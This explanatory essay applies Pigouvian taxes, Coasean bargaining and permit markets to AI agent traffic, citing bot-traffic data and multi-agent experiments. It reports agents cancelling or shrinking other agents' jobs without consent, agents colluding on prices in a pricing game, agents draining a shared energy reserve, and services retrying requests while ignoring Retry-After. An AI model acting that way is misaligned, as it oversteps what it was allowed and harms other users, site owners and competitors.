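# Pricing the harms that large populations of AI agents impose on others

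## What costs do AI agents impose on others, and how could they be priced?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as visiting websites or calling other online services, to carry out tasks with little human direction. One person can run many agents, each agent can send many requests, and together they can slow or overload services that other people depend on. Economists have studied similar harms, such as factory smoke, crowded roads and overfished seas, and have worked out several ways to make the people who cause them pay. Researchers have begun to ask whether the same remedies would work on the people and companies that run AI agents.

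### A weather site at seven in the morning

People use OpenClaw to run AI agents on their own computers, and ClawHub is a public directory of add-ons for it. Every agent that follows the instructions in one add-on, Peter Steinberger's *Weather*, requests forecasts from one of two free services, wttr.in and Open-Meteo, neither of which requires an access key. ClawHub lists about 2,400 current installs of *Weather*.

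The rest of this case is hypothetical. A volunteer runs a small, free weather site on one rented server, which answers requests one at a time and takes a hundredth of a second for each. Three thousand people have told their agents to prepare a briefing at seven each morning, and all the agents get the forecast from this site. Nobody waits at four in the morning, but at seven 3,000 requests arrive together and the last is answered after thirty seconds. A cyclist who opens the page in a browser at that moment waits too, or gives up. Some agents receive no answer in time and send the request again, which lengthens the queue. The volunteer can pay more each month to rent a larger server, while each request costs its sender a tiny fraction of a cent.

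The harm to the cyclist and the volunteer is an externality, a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people who took no part in the decision and that the action's price leaves out. The private cost of a request is what its sender bears, here a little electricity and computing. The social cost is the sender's cost plus everyone else's. When the private cost is lower than the social cost, people do too much of the activity. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010) explains this with the example of a polluting factory whose owners consider only their own expenses.

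The useful quantity for setting a price is the marginal external cost, the harm that one more unit of an activity does to everyone else. A count of requests alone doesn't measure this harm, which depends on when a request arrives and who is waiting. One more request at the head of the seven o'clock queue delays 3,000 others by a hundredth of a second each, or thirty seconds in total, while the same request at four in the morning delays nobody. Most of those thirty seconds do little harm, because an agent that gets its forecast half a minute late while its owner is asleep loses almost nothing. The harm falls mainly on the few people waiting at a browser.

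To internalize a cost is to make whoever causes it take it into account, usually by making them pay it. If a request at seven cost its sender a cent and a request at six cost nothing, many owners would move their briefings to six. Others would share requests, since one agent could fetch the Lyon forecast for every agent in Lyon. A few would still pay the cent, which is consistent with the aim of removing only the requests that are worth less than the trouble they cause. Internalizing a cost doesn't require compensating the people harmed. CORE Econ's *Market successes and failures* names a rule that drivers pay everyone they harm as the most obvious remedy for the harms of driving. But a driver who pays the same sum to the treasury has just as much reason to leave the car at home, even if the neighbours receive none of it.

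Real sites do slow down in this way, though the usual cause is crawlers, programs that collect web pages in bulk for search or AI training. *Tabletop news portal EN World fights server slowdowns under 90,000 AI bots* (Girdwood, 2026) describes severe slowdowns at an independent games site while bots copied its archives, and *University libraries are being swarmed by AI bots* (Maimann, 2026) reports bots slowing or crashing library sites meant for students and the public. Traffic figures often count crawlers and agents together as bots, but agents may be a small part of that traffic. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites a count by the internet company Cloudflare in which bots made 57.5% of webpage requests, while in the data from *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)* (Packer, 2026), agents browsing for a person made up 0.2% of visitors. The economics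 is the same for both, because a request uses server capacity whether it comes from a crawler or an agent.

### Charge for the harm, or bargain over it

The British economist Arthur Pigou described the classic version of this problem in *The Economics of Welfare*, first published in 1920. One person provides a paid service to another and, in doing so, harms others who have no practical way to obtain compensation. One of Pigou's examples was factory smoke, which dirtied laundry and damaged buildings, a "heavy uncharged loss on the community". Another was motor cars that wore out the roads. Pigou argued that the state should tax such activities, and Britain already taxed petrol and cars and spent the proceeds on roads. A tax on each unit of an activity, set equal to its marginal external cost, is now called a Pigouvian tax. Applied to the weather site, it would make a request at seven more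 expensive than one at four by the value of the extra waiting and wear.

Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that this framing hides half of the problem. A confectioner's machines disturb the doctor next door, but silencing them harms the confectioner, so the sensible course is to avoid the greater harm. If the two can bargain at no cost, they will reach the arrangement that produces the most value, whoever holds the legal right at the start. The volunteer, for instance, might be able to store ready-made forecasts and serve them almost for free, in which case driving the agents away would be wasteful. Coase also noted that bargaining has costs, because people must find each other, negotiate, draw up terms and check that everyone keeps to them. With many parties, this is often too expensive to be worth doing. One volunteer facing the unknown owners of 3,000 agents is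 close to that situation, unless software can do the bargaining.

Setting a tax requires knowing roughly how large the harm is, while bargaining requires someone to have a clear right, either to send requests or to refuse them, because otherwise there is nothing to trade.

### What agents change

People have always crowded shared services. Three ordinary limits kept the crowding down, and AI agents weaken all three.

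A person can do only one thing at a time, but an agent's owner can start a hundred copies for the price of the computing. Copies that use the same model or add-on are likely to go to the same place, perhaps at the same hour. Something similar already happens with crawlers. EFF, the American digital-rights group, notes that many bots work for the same purpose at once, and suggests that AI companies could use shared data providers instead of each copying every site, seemingly every day.

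People also get tired and stop. Someone waiting for a decision on a benefit claim might check the agency's website once a week. An AI agent can check every ten minutes, day and night, and alert its user only when something changes. The user learns of the decision a little sooner and doesn't notice the thousand or so visits a week that found nothing new.

Many institutions have relied on friction to limit demand without deciding to. A long form, a confusing portal or a time-consuming legal letter will deter a person whose claim is small. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, argue from a simple model that people file a request when they expect the benefit to outweigh the effort, so a tool that makes filing easier brings in requests that were not worthwhile before. They think courts and tax offices are exposed because complexity, rather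 than any deliberate limit, has held demand down. They call the resulting surges agentic flooding, and they distinguish a rise in the number of requests from a rise in the length and complexity of each. A cap on filings per person does not limit their length, so an official would still have to read a single filing of several thousand pages.

So far, the evidence is mostly about text that has become easy to produce. In almost all the cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, a language model wrote the document and a person submitted it by hand. They make no claim about how much of any surge AI caused. But the mechanism is the same whether a person or an agent submits the document, and an agent that can also fill in the online form removes the remaining effort.

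Friction is not always worth keeping, since some of the people it deterred were entitled to the benefit and needed it. *RADAR* (2026), a study of how well AI systems can find and use government websites, separates pages that give information, such as eligibility rules and fees, from pages that handle logins, payments and identity checks, where an obstacle often serves a legitimate purpose. Helping an entitled person to claim is a gain. The cost that needs pricing is the strain on a service that cannot expand as fast as its caseload, which falls on the next person in the queue.

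### Losses that no tax should touch

Not every loss an agent causes is an external cost in the economist's sense. Suppose a shopping agent finds a kettle for $40 at the user's regular shop and the same model for $34 elsewhere, and buys the cheaper one. The regular shop has lost a sale, and its owner may be as annoyed as the volunteer with the slow weather site. But the buyer has saved $6 and another shop has made a sale, so money has moved between them without any resources being wasted.

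Pigou called it a fallacy to count such losses as a social cost. If they counted, railways would have had to compensate the canals, and towns could have refused licences to motor buses in order to protect their trams. What the old producers lose through lower prices, their customers gain. Economists call these effects pecuniary externalities because they work through prices, and standard theory does not tax them. (There are exceptions, chiefly in finance, where people who cannot borrow or insure themselves freely may suffer more from a price change than others gain.)

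The same shopping trip can also impose a real external cost. If the agent loaded twenty pages at each of sixty shops, all sixty shops' servers handled the traffic though only one shop made a sale, and human customers on those sites may have waited longer. Real costs use up resources such as server capacity, electricity, and the time of people who wait or of officials and volunteers who read what agents send. A tax on agent traffic should reflect the page loads but not the lost sale.

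Writers on AI do not always separate external costs from the effects of competition. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers an agent that places an order, and lists among the outsiders affected the vendor, a rival whose revenue changes, the manufacturer, and workers whom a faulty safety-critical part might injure. The danger to the workers is an external cost on any definition. The change in the rival's revenue is an effect of competition, and making operators pay for it would protect expensive shops from cheaper ones.

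Lost advertising income is a harder case. When an agent reads a news article and reports the answer to its user, the publisher bears the usually tiny cost of serving the page and loses the advertising income from a human reader, which is often the larger sum. Unlike delay or wear, this loss resembles the free-rider problem, in which too little money reaches the producer of a good because people can enjoy it without paying. A congestion charge would do little here, because the publisher would lose the income even if its servers had spare capacity.

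### Who could pay, and how

Every version of the problem involves five parties. The user is the person an agent works for. The operator is the person or company that runs the agent and could be made to pay for what the agent does. Someone who runs OpenClaw on a laptop is both user and operator, while a company that hosts agents for its customers is only the operator. The developer is the company that builds the model the agent runs on. The site owner provides the service and pays for its servers or staff. Other users are everyone else who depends on that service, including the users of other agents, who slow down both the cyclist and one another.

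Real supply chains involve more parties than this. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, count cloud providers and data-centre operators among the possible taxpayers for AI. In the weather case, the author of a shared add-on is also involved, because their choice of website determines where thousands of agents go. The operator is the natural starting point because it decides how many agents to run and how often. But a developer can change the behaviour of all the agents at once, for example by making them wait longer before they repeat a failed request.

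Five instruments could put the cost on one of these parties:

- Under a tax, the state charges a set amount for each unit of activity, such as a request.
- Under a quota, an authority or a site owner fixes how much of the activity each party may carry out, say a hundred requests an hour.
- In a permit market, also called cap-and-trade, an authority fixes the total amount of the activity, divides it into permits and lets the holders trade them.
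- With an access fee, the site owner charges for entry or for each request and keeps the money.
- Under liability, the law obliges those who have harmed others to compensate them after the harm has happened.

The permit market draws on both Pigou and Coase, since the authority decides how much harm to allow and trading settles who may cause it. The usual argument for it, as given by the online economics library Econlib, is that those who can cut back cheaply do so and sell their permits to those who cannot. For example, an owner who does not mind getting the forecast at six would sell a seven o'clock permit to an owner who does mind. In *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*, Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2025) apply the idea to populations of learning software agents, and find it attractive because no central authority has to work out the right price.

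The instruments also differ in how much anyone must know about a particular agent. Liability requires tracing the harm to an actor, because a court has to decide whose agent did the damage. But a site that collects a fee before answering a request does not need to know who sent it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* holds that an externality can be internalized only if someone can trace it to an actor, which is right for liability but too strong as a general rule.

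Any pricing instrument has to be based on a quantity that rises and falls with the harm. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) discusses taxes on the electricity, carbon emissions or computing operations of AI companies, and a "token tax" on the units of text that AI models generate for paying users. These taxes might save energy or raise revenue, but they would do little for the weather site, because a forecast request uses the same few tokens at four in the morning as at seven.

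## How large are the costs so far, and who bears them?

In June 2026 Cloudflare announced that bots now request more web pages than people do, making about 57% of the requests it counted. Cloudflare runs a content delivery network, a worldwide set of computers that pass pages from websites to their visitors. More than a fifth of the web uses it, according to *Content Independence Day, one year on* by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, so its count is the best-known measure of automated traffic. But the count covers only one kind of request, and AI agents make few requests of that kind.

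### What the 57% counts

The 57% bot share for June counts only requests for HTML, the format web pages are written in, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Bots' share of all web traffic that month was 35.2%, according to TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), which uses the same Cloudflare data. The HTML share is higher because a person's browser also requests the pictures, scripts and fonts that go with a page, often dozens of files, while a bot that wants only the text can stop after requesting the page itself. The HTML count may still be the better guide to a site's costs, because a server often has to assemble a page from a database, while a picture is usually a ready-made file.

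The crossing was also less sudden than the announcement suggested. Bots already made more HTML requests than people over 2025 as a whole, and most of those requests came from bots unconnected with AI. PPC Land reported from Cloudflare's annual review that people made 43.5% of requests and bots unconnected with AI made 47.9%. Google's crawler, which serves both search and AI training, made 4.5%, and all other AI bots together made 4.2%.

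Agents make up a small part of AI traffic. Cloudflare's *New options to manage AI traffic* (2026) defines agent traffic as automated activity in real time on a person's behalf, including both a chatbot fetching a page to answer a question and an AI system operating a browser. In September 2025, user-triggered requests made up about 2% of AI bot activity on Cloudflare's network. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fastly, a rival network, had found about a fifth a few months earlier. The estimates differ tenfold, but even a fifth of AI bots' 4.2% share of HTML requests is less than 1% of the total.

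That share is growing quickly. Fetches for chatbot users grew more than fifteenfold on Cloudflare's network during 2025. DataDome, which sells protection against bots, recorded 12.5 million requests from AI-operated browsers in August 2026 and 58.2 million in September, the month in which Meta released its Muse agent to everyone. *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026) compares this with nearly 25 billion requests from AI bots of all kinds in the quarter, about half of them from two Meta crawlers. Even the September figure is under 1% of an average month's AI traffic. Agents make up a much larger share of the traffic on services built for software. Osmonbekov reports that agents send 70% of the data-access commands that the payments company Stripe receives. Most of those sending commands to Stripe are its customers, though, and it can bill them.

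All these counts may understate agent traffic, because an agent that uses an ordinary browser and doesn't identify itself as a bot can pass for a person. The labels are also unstable. Weiss and colleagues put AI training at 52% of crawler requests in June 2026, with more than 36% from crawlers that mix training with search or agent use. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of that mixed traffic serves agents. TechnologyChecker's *AI Crawler Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) found that Cloudflare had since reclassified between four and eight percentage points of past requests from search to training.

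Cloudflare sells tools for blocking bots and charging them, so it gains when site owners worry about automated traffic. A hostile blog post, flyingpenguin's *Cloudflare CEO is Lying to You About the Bot Traffic Jump*, accuses the company of publicising the HTML figure because it was the alarming one, and of blaming agents for what training crawlers do. "Lying" seems too strong for a real figure with the wrong label, but Cloudflare's own data support the second complaint. The effects of crawlers on websites are good evidence of what heavy automated traffic costs, but weak evidence that agents have already caused those costs.

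### Why a bot's request costs more than a person's

A delivery network stores copies of pages that visitors have recently requested in a cache. When someone asks for a page that is in the cache, the network sends the copy, and the website's own server, called the origin, does no work. When the page is missing, which is called a cache miss, the network has to fetch it from the origin. This takes longer and uses the origin's computing power, and the website may have to pay for the data that leaves its servers.

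People mostly want the same few pages, so a small cache can answer most of their requests. Suppose a cache has room for only a site's 100 most popular pages, and a crawler requests 100 old ones. None of the old pages is in the cache, so the origin server has to produce them all. Many networks, including Cloudflare's, make room for new pages by discarding whatever has gone longest without a request. If the crawler finishes before anyone requests the popular pages again, they will all have been discarded, and the next reader of each will have to wait for the origin server to produce it. The crawler's 100 requests therefore lead the server to produce 200 pages, half of which a log would attribute to human readers.

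AI traffic does tend to look like this crawler's. In *Why we're rethinking cache for the AI era*, Wildani and Ahmad note that more than 90% of pages in Common Crawl, a large public crawl of the web, have unique content. They also modelled an AI agent that searches, reads and then searches again to improve its answer. In each round, typically 70% to 100% of the pages it fetched were new. Crawlers can also run many copies at once, and since the copies don't share downloads, several may request the same page.

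Wildani and Ahmad work at Cloudflare and did this research with a group at ETH Zurich. In the underlying paper, *Rethinking Web Cache Design for the AI Era*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested a prototype delivery network modelled on that of Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, and found that even modest amounts of AI traffic made its caches much less efficient. Chen and colleagues, summarising earlier research, report that cache misses double when AI makes up a quarter of the traffic and triple when it makes up all of it. If cached copies used to answer 90 of every 100 requests, a doubling of misses means that the origin has to produce 20 pages instead of 10 for the same number of visits.

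The effect on a working network has been milder so far. Wildani and Ahmad compared one part of Cloudflare's network with and without the AI crawlers it could identify. With the crawlers, the cache answered a clearly smaller share of requests, but they call the impact "still relatively limited". They also report early experiments suggesting that a different rule for discarding cached pages might let human visitors do as well as if the bots were absent. If the network can remove much of the harm by changing its software, a charge on bots should cover only the remaining harm, plus perhaps the cost of the change.

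Much of the traffic is also of little use to its senders. PPC Land reports that more than half of the crawling by bots that Cloudflare classes as legitimate re-fetches pages that have not changed since the last visit. SEOmator's *Crawl Waste Report 2026* (2026) found in Cloudflare's data that only 45.9% of crawler requests in the four weeks to 19 July returned a page, while sites refused another 20.6%. Refusing a request costs a site very little, but sending an unchanged page can cost as much as sending a new one. A crawler's owner often can't know whether a page has changed without requesting it, and each request costs the owner almost nothing, so the repeat requests continue. In October 2026 Cloudflare (2026) announced work with OpenAI on reducing these wasted requests, which would save both sides money without a tax.

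### Agents that do not wait

The best independent evidence on agents specifically comes from Chen and colleagues, most of them at KAUST, a university in Saudi Arabia. They set up two websites with a unique code on every test page. From September to November 2026, they asked commercial AI services questions that the services could answer only by reading those pages, and used the sites' logs to count the requests each question caused. The table gives the number of requests per question, except in the last row, which gives the number of redirects the service followed.

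| Response from the site | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal page (median) | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Temporary server error | 3–8 | 1 | 5–7 |
| Page refused or missing | 1 | 1 | 4–14 |
| Endless redirect | 1 | 9 | 57–77 |

So the cost of a question depends a good deal on who built the software that answers it. The second row matters most for congestion, because an overloaded server often returns this kind of error, and repeated requests then do the most harm. None of the services acted on Retry-After, an instruction a site can send to tell a visitor how long to wait before trying again.

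Chen and colleagues also found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI keep the pages they fetch and use them to answer other people's questions, for about half an hour in some cases and for a day or more in others. One fetch can then serve many users, which reduces requests to websites but gives some users old information. A popular page may therefore receive fewer requests from agents than it would have from the same people using browsers, but the practice doesn't reduce requests to rarely read pages.

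### What the hosts report

Wikimedia, which sells no protection against bots, has published some of the clearest figures of any host. According to the summary by Chen and colleagues, bots account for about 35% of its page views but more than 65% of its most expensive requests, which its regional caches cannot answer. Taken at face value, these figures imply that a bot's page view is about three and a half times as likely as a person's to result in an expensive request. Wikimedia also saw a 50% rise in bandwidth for images and other media, which it attributed to bots collecting pictures for AI training.

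Smaller hosts mostly report slow or failing services, and Wildani and Ahmad collected several accounts. At Fedora, which distributes free software, crawlers went through the entire store of software packages, and human users got slow responses. SourceHut, where programmers keep code, became unstable, and the social network Diaspora went down at times. The Community Science Institute, a non-profit that publishes water-quality data for New York State, estimated that 80% to 95% of its traffic over 20 days came from AI crawlers and other bots. The estimate is rough because it is based on how regular and repetitive the visits looked. Limits on each visitor had not helped, because the bots together overloaded the server even though each stayed within its limit. The institute was happy to give its data away, and the system it describes in *Protecting Small Organizations from AI Bots with Logrip*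 (2025) was meant to keep the site usable for people.

Hosts that defend themselves against crawlers pass part of the cost on to other people. Fedora blocked whole ranges of internet addresses and even some countries, which presumably shut out people there who had nothing to do with the crawling. Their loss is part of the external cost of the crawling, although hosting bills don't include it.

Few hosts have put a dollar figure on these costs. Read the Docs, which publishes documentation for software projects, is an exception. It reported in July 2024 that a single crawler had downloaded 73 terabytes in one month and cost it more than $5,000 in bandwidth, or about seven cents a gigabyte. At this rate, a dollar pays for sending roughly 150,000 pages of 100 kilobytes each, so a charge that covered only bandwidth would be far too small to affect most individual requests. It would matter for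 bots that repeatedly download very large files, as happened at Read the Docs.

Waiting could easily cost more than bandwidth. Suppose a crawler delays 1,000 readers by two seconds each. Together they lose 33 minutes, worth about $11 at $20 an hour, which would pay for the bandwidth of more than 1.5 million pages. Two seconds of a reader's time may not be worth two seconds' wages, though, and hosts rarely know how many people waited or gave up. The hours that staff and volunteers spend identifying and blocking bots also usually go unpriced. These sums exclude lost advertising income, which is not a cost of congestion.

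### Reviewers' time

A site can rent a larger server within minutes, but a small software project needs much longer to find more people who understand its code. Every report sent to the project takes up some of its maintainers' time.

Curl is a free data-transfer program that a great many other products contain, and for years the project paid people who found security flaws in it. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in July 2025 that the project was receiving about two reports a week, that around a fifth of that year's reports were "AI slop", and that only about 5% had described a real flaw. Three or four members of the security team each spent half an hour, and sometimes as long as three hours, on every report, so a report took at least an hour and a half of skilled work. The team therefore spent at least thirty hours reading about twenty reports to find one real flaw. By Stenberg's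 estimate, about four of those twenty were AI slop, which took at least six hours to review. Most of the invalid reports were not among those he classed as AI slop.

The reward made the problem worse because it encouraged people to send in reports they hadn't checked, and they faced no penalty if a report was wrong. Stenberg ended it in January 2026 to remove that incentive, but the project also gave up a way to attract good reports. That loss is hard to measure because nobody can count the flaws that go unreported.

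People sent most of those reports themselves, as with the filings that Schmitz and colleagues collected from government services. But agents have started to reach the forms used for such submissions. In DataDome's sample of Muse traffic, 8.9% of requests went to sensitive pages such as logins, payments and forms. Forms received 81% of those, or about 7% of all the agent's requests. The agent may not have submitted every form it opened, and machines can process many forms without human help. When a form does need a person, a request that takes an agent little effort can take up an hour of an official's or a volunteer's day.

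## How do groups of AI agents treat a shared resource?

Website logs record how much automated traffic arrives, but not what the same agents would have done if the server were smaller, the group were larger or they had to pay. To study this, researchers put language-model agents in simulated worlds and change one condition at a time. Much of this work builds on GovSim (2024), which gave groups of agents a renewable resource to share. Most groups failed to preserve it, as Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) note in *Draining the Energy Commons*. Most of the 2026 experiments also don't charge agents, so they are evidence of how agents behave when use is free.

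### Four agents and a shared reserve

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues built their own version around an energy reserve. Four copies of one model each acted for a user with spare electricity by day and too little at night. An agent could store electricity privately, add to or draw on the shared reserve, or switch off part of its user's demand. The reserve held up to 60 kilowatt-hours, started half full and refilled much as a fish stock does. Each day it gained rS(1 − S/K) kilowatt-hours, where S is the amount in the reserve, K is its capacity and r sets the speed of regrowth. The gain is zero when the reserve is empty or full, and largest, at rK/4, when it is half full.

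After using their own electricity, the four users together still needed 11 kilowatt-hours a night from the shared reserve. When the reserve could regrow by at least that much, agents running on GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 all kept it in good condition. When it could regrow by at most 9.17 kilowatt-hours, they emptied it in 29 of 30 runs of 24 rounds, although they could have saved it by reducing demand.

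Each agent had instructions to keep its own user's electricity running, along with a warning that heavy use could reduce future capacity for the whole group. Selfishness alone does not explain why the agents drained the reserve. The researchers calculated that selfish users would preserve it under the same rules if they gave each round 95% of the weight of the one before, but would drain it about as far as the models did if they gave it 90%. The agents therefore hurt themselves as well as one another, and more than 90% of the shortages came in the second half of the runs. A tax makes users pay for the harm they do to others, but these agents were already neglecting harm to themselves. More reasoning effort removed most of the shortfall for Gemini and none of it for the other two models.

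### Larger groups, and jobs that nobody ranks

The agents made every decision in *Draining the Energy Commons*. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) added simulated users who could change their agents. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote more than 9,000 strategies for three games, half under instructions such as "selfish" and half under ones such as "altruistic", and turned each strategy into a program. Each of the 512 users ran one program, and users tended to copy the model and attitude of others who earned more.

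In one game, players harvest a shared stock over 20 rounds, each taking either half or all of an equal share. If everyone takes their full share in the first round, the stock never recovers. When users played in groups of four, the population's total was 91% of the way from the worst possible to the best. In groups of 64 it was 15%, and selfish set-ups made up about four-fifths of the population. Groups of four probably did better because all four users will sometimes happen to be restrained, which almost never happens with 64, and they then earn so much that others copy them.

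Agents can waste a shared resource by using it for less valuable jobs, as well as by overusing it. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) found that agents serving different people rarely put the most valuable jobs first. In one of their four settings, between four and sixteen researchers each had an agent with a queue of computing jobs, and all the agents drew on an overnight budget too small to run every job. Teams of agents on Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible value when they could message one another and 7% when they could not. A single agent acting for all the researchers achieved 64%.

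Many agents in the larger teams did nothing. With GPT-5.6-sol, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 82% in teams of four to 25% in teams of sixteen. Teams also spent much of the budget on jobs they never finished. GPT and Qwen agents did some rationing by cancelling or shrinking other agents' jobs without consent, about four to seven times a run. Runs in which this happened usually scored higher.

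Paliskara and colleagues then added a leader, an extra agent that had no jobs of its own and was told to rank everyone's jobs by value. Teams of four and eight now did better than the single agent. A price could do some of this ranking without a leader by screening out jobs worth less than the price. But each agent would have to know roughly what its job was worth and hold back when the price was higher.

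### Why similar agents move together

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, ran seven agents on small language models (124 to 410 million parameters) and gave them a shared resource with room for one to six users. In each of 500 rounds, an agent either tried to use the resource or held back. It gained a point for using the resource when there was room or holding back when there was not, and otherwise lost a point. Agents that ran on varied models and learned from their results overloaded the resource more often than agents that chose independently at random when there was room for three or fewer, but did better when there was room for four or more. The random agents had an advantage because Johnson set their probability of trying to use the resource to its capacity divided by seven.

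The arithmetic behind this result applies to any group. A block of s agents that always make the same choice adds to the variance of total demand in proportion to s². Seven independent agents contribute 7 units of variance. The most sophisticated agents in the experiment typically formed two opposing blocks of three, with one agent on its own, which gives 9 + 9 + 1 = 19. A single herd of seven gives 49. Average demand can be the same in all three cases, but in the herd either all seven agents use the resource at once or none do.

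Larger models do not obviously avoid the problem. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) ran a similar game with three or four agents on commercial models. They found overload in 72.5% of rounds with the larger models and 53.8% with the smaller ones. If each agent had instead decided by flipping a coin with suitable odds, overload would have occurred in 26% or 31% of rounds, depending on the set-up. The comparison between larger and smaller models is weak evidence that more capable models do worse, because the two sets of runs differed in other ways and all the models are now old.

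The clearest case of similar agents crowding together comes from a game with two roads. Each road takes 20 + 80n/N minutes when n of N commuters choose it, so an even split gives everyone a one-hour trip. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 agents on GPT-5.4-mini choose a road every day for 60 days. When a daily message named the road that had been less crowded the day before, the average trip took 64 minutes. When the researchers added a sentence warning that many drivers might see the message and switch, about 96% of the agents chose the road that had been more crowded, and the average trip rose to 95 minutes.

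Any one agent could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 by being the only one to switch roads. Most of the reasons the agents gave mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road, and since they all had the same model and the same message, hardly any switched. The pattern lasted for all 100 rounds the researchers ran, even though each prompt listed the agent's own recent travel times. Agents on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash also avoided the emptier road more after the warning, but the warning added only about three and five minutes to their trips, respectively. Agents on the newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, crowded onto one road even without the warning.

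Groups of 20 people who received the same message and warning averaged 62 minutes. Some habitually took the recommended road and others habitually avoided it, which kept traffic nearly even across the roads. In groups of 15 agents and five people, the people learned to take the road the agents avoided and averaged 44 minutes, while the agents averaged 80. The agents bore the harm here because the people had an empty road to take, an alternative the cyclist at the weather site doesn't have.

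Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports the same uniformity in less artificial tasks. When 30 agents running the same model started building a game at the same moment, 18 of them named their code branch "mvp-game-loop". In another test, agents managed job queues for a system with limited capacity and had no way to coordinate. They soon wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests.

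### Capacity that nobody uses

Agents that make the same choice can also leave a resource idle. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 16 agents one job each, four rounds to finish it and a choice of two servers. The larger server was down for the first two rounds and could then handle six jobs a round, while the smaller one could handle two a round throughout. The agents' status report was always two rounds out of date, so it still listed the larger server as down after it had recovered.

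In one version of the test, agents running on GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 never chose the recovered server in 1,152 decisions when their instructions didn't mention recovery. When the instructions explained that the server might recover, up to 99% of agents tried it, depending on the model and the layout of the report.

The researchers then showed agents a record of a successful job on the larger server. Nine jobs remained, and the two servers together could complete eight in the one round left. In four of the five models tested, all or nearly all of the agents chose the larger server, which completed six jobs and rejected the rest while the smaller one stood idle. Agents running the fifth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, tended to choose the smaller server and completed fewer than five jobs. If each agent had independently chosen the larger server with a probability of 74%, the group would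 have completed 7.4 jobs on average.

Making the agents differ from one another helped. The researchers put a random number in each prompt and gave no instructions for using it. The table gives the average number of jobs completed in the last round, out of a possible eight.

| Number in the prompt | GPT-6.1 Sol | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 5.04 | 6.00 |
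| The same for all nine agents | 5.12 | 5.50 | 6.00 |
| Different for each agent | 7.25 | 7.25 | 6.00 |

Between the last two rows, the overall share of requests going to the larger server hardly changed for Sol or Gemini, but agents in the same group now split up between the servers. Haiku did not use the numbers, so models can't be relied on to spread out their own requests. Ordinary software can do this more dependably. For example, the developer of a weather add-on could have each copy pick a random minute between six and seven.

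### Do agents respond to a price?

The Kelly mechanism, which Frank Kelly proposed for data networks in 1997, divides a fixed capacity among bidders. Each agent pays what it bids and receives a proportional share of the capacity. An agent that bids $2 when the bids total $10 gets a fifth of the capacity. The price of the whole capacity is the sum of the bids, so it rises with demand and nobody has to set it in advance. If every bidder treats the price as fixed, the mechanism divides the capacity efficiently. Bidders large enough to affect the price will hold their bids down, which can lose up to a quarter of the possible value.

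Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had Gemini Pro agents play this game. If two agents each value the whole capacity at 2 and both bid 0.5, each gets half, worth 1, and is left with 0.5 after paying its bid. Neither can gain by changing only its own bid. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half but is left with 0.9.

Agents told to consider only the current round settled on the higher bids, as theory predicts for selfish players. The researchers then wrote a prompt explaining that everyone would save money if they all bid lower, and suggesting how to signal this to an opponent. The agents lowered their bids together. Agents in larger groups that could see only the total of the bids behaved somewhat erratically, although an agent needs only that total to work out its best bid.

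Yao and colleagues treat the low bids as a success because they measure welfare by what the bidders have left, which leaves out whoever receives the money. If a website sold its capacity this way, a drop in bids from 0.5 to 0.1 would cut its income by four-fifths. The agents would still use just as much of the server, because the Kelly mechanism divides all the capacity among them at any price. Yao and colleagues' prompt invited the agents to collude, but other agents have colluded uninvited. In a pricing game that Anthropic ran, agents acting as rival sellers matched one another's prices to the penny even when they had no way to exchange messages.

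*Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (Qian, 2026) tested how strongly agents react as an incentive grows. Twenty agents on Claude Opus 4.8 chose among 16 positions over 18 rounds. One reward rose to a peak at position 12, while a separate bonus, available only at position 0, worked like a payment for staying away from the peak. Agents also earned a little for sitting together. Before the runs, Qian publicly registered predictions, including that the group's average position would shift smoothly as the incentives changed.

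Instead, the group jumped between two positions. Whenever the bonus was larger than the peak reward, all 20 agents sat at position 0 in every round that counted. When it was smaller, they nearly always gathered at or near position 12. When the two were fairly close, chance could decide the outcome: with a bonus of 6 and a peak reward of 8.4, seven runs ended near the reward and one near the bonus. Under Qian's own rules, the test was formally inconclusive, because the theory applies only to agents that stay spread out, and these never did.

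One would also expect 20 copies of a model with identical payouts to switch suddenly. Demand for most goods falls smoothly as the price rises because buyers differ in what they would pay. Qian's agents had no such differences, and the reward for company made their choices even more alike. Agents working for real users have tasks of different value, so a charge might affect them more gradually.

### The agent and the operator

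Yao and Qian both put the price or payout into the agent's prompt. A tax could also work without the agent seeing a price, if the operator receives a bill and changes the agent, but neither paper tests this.

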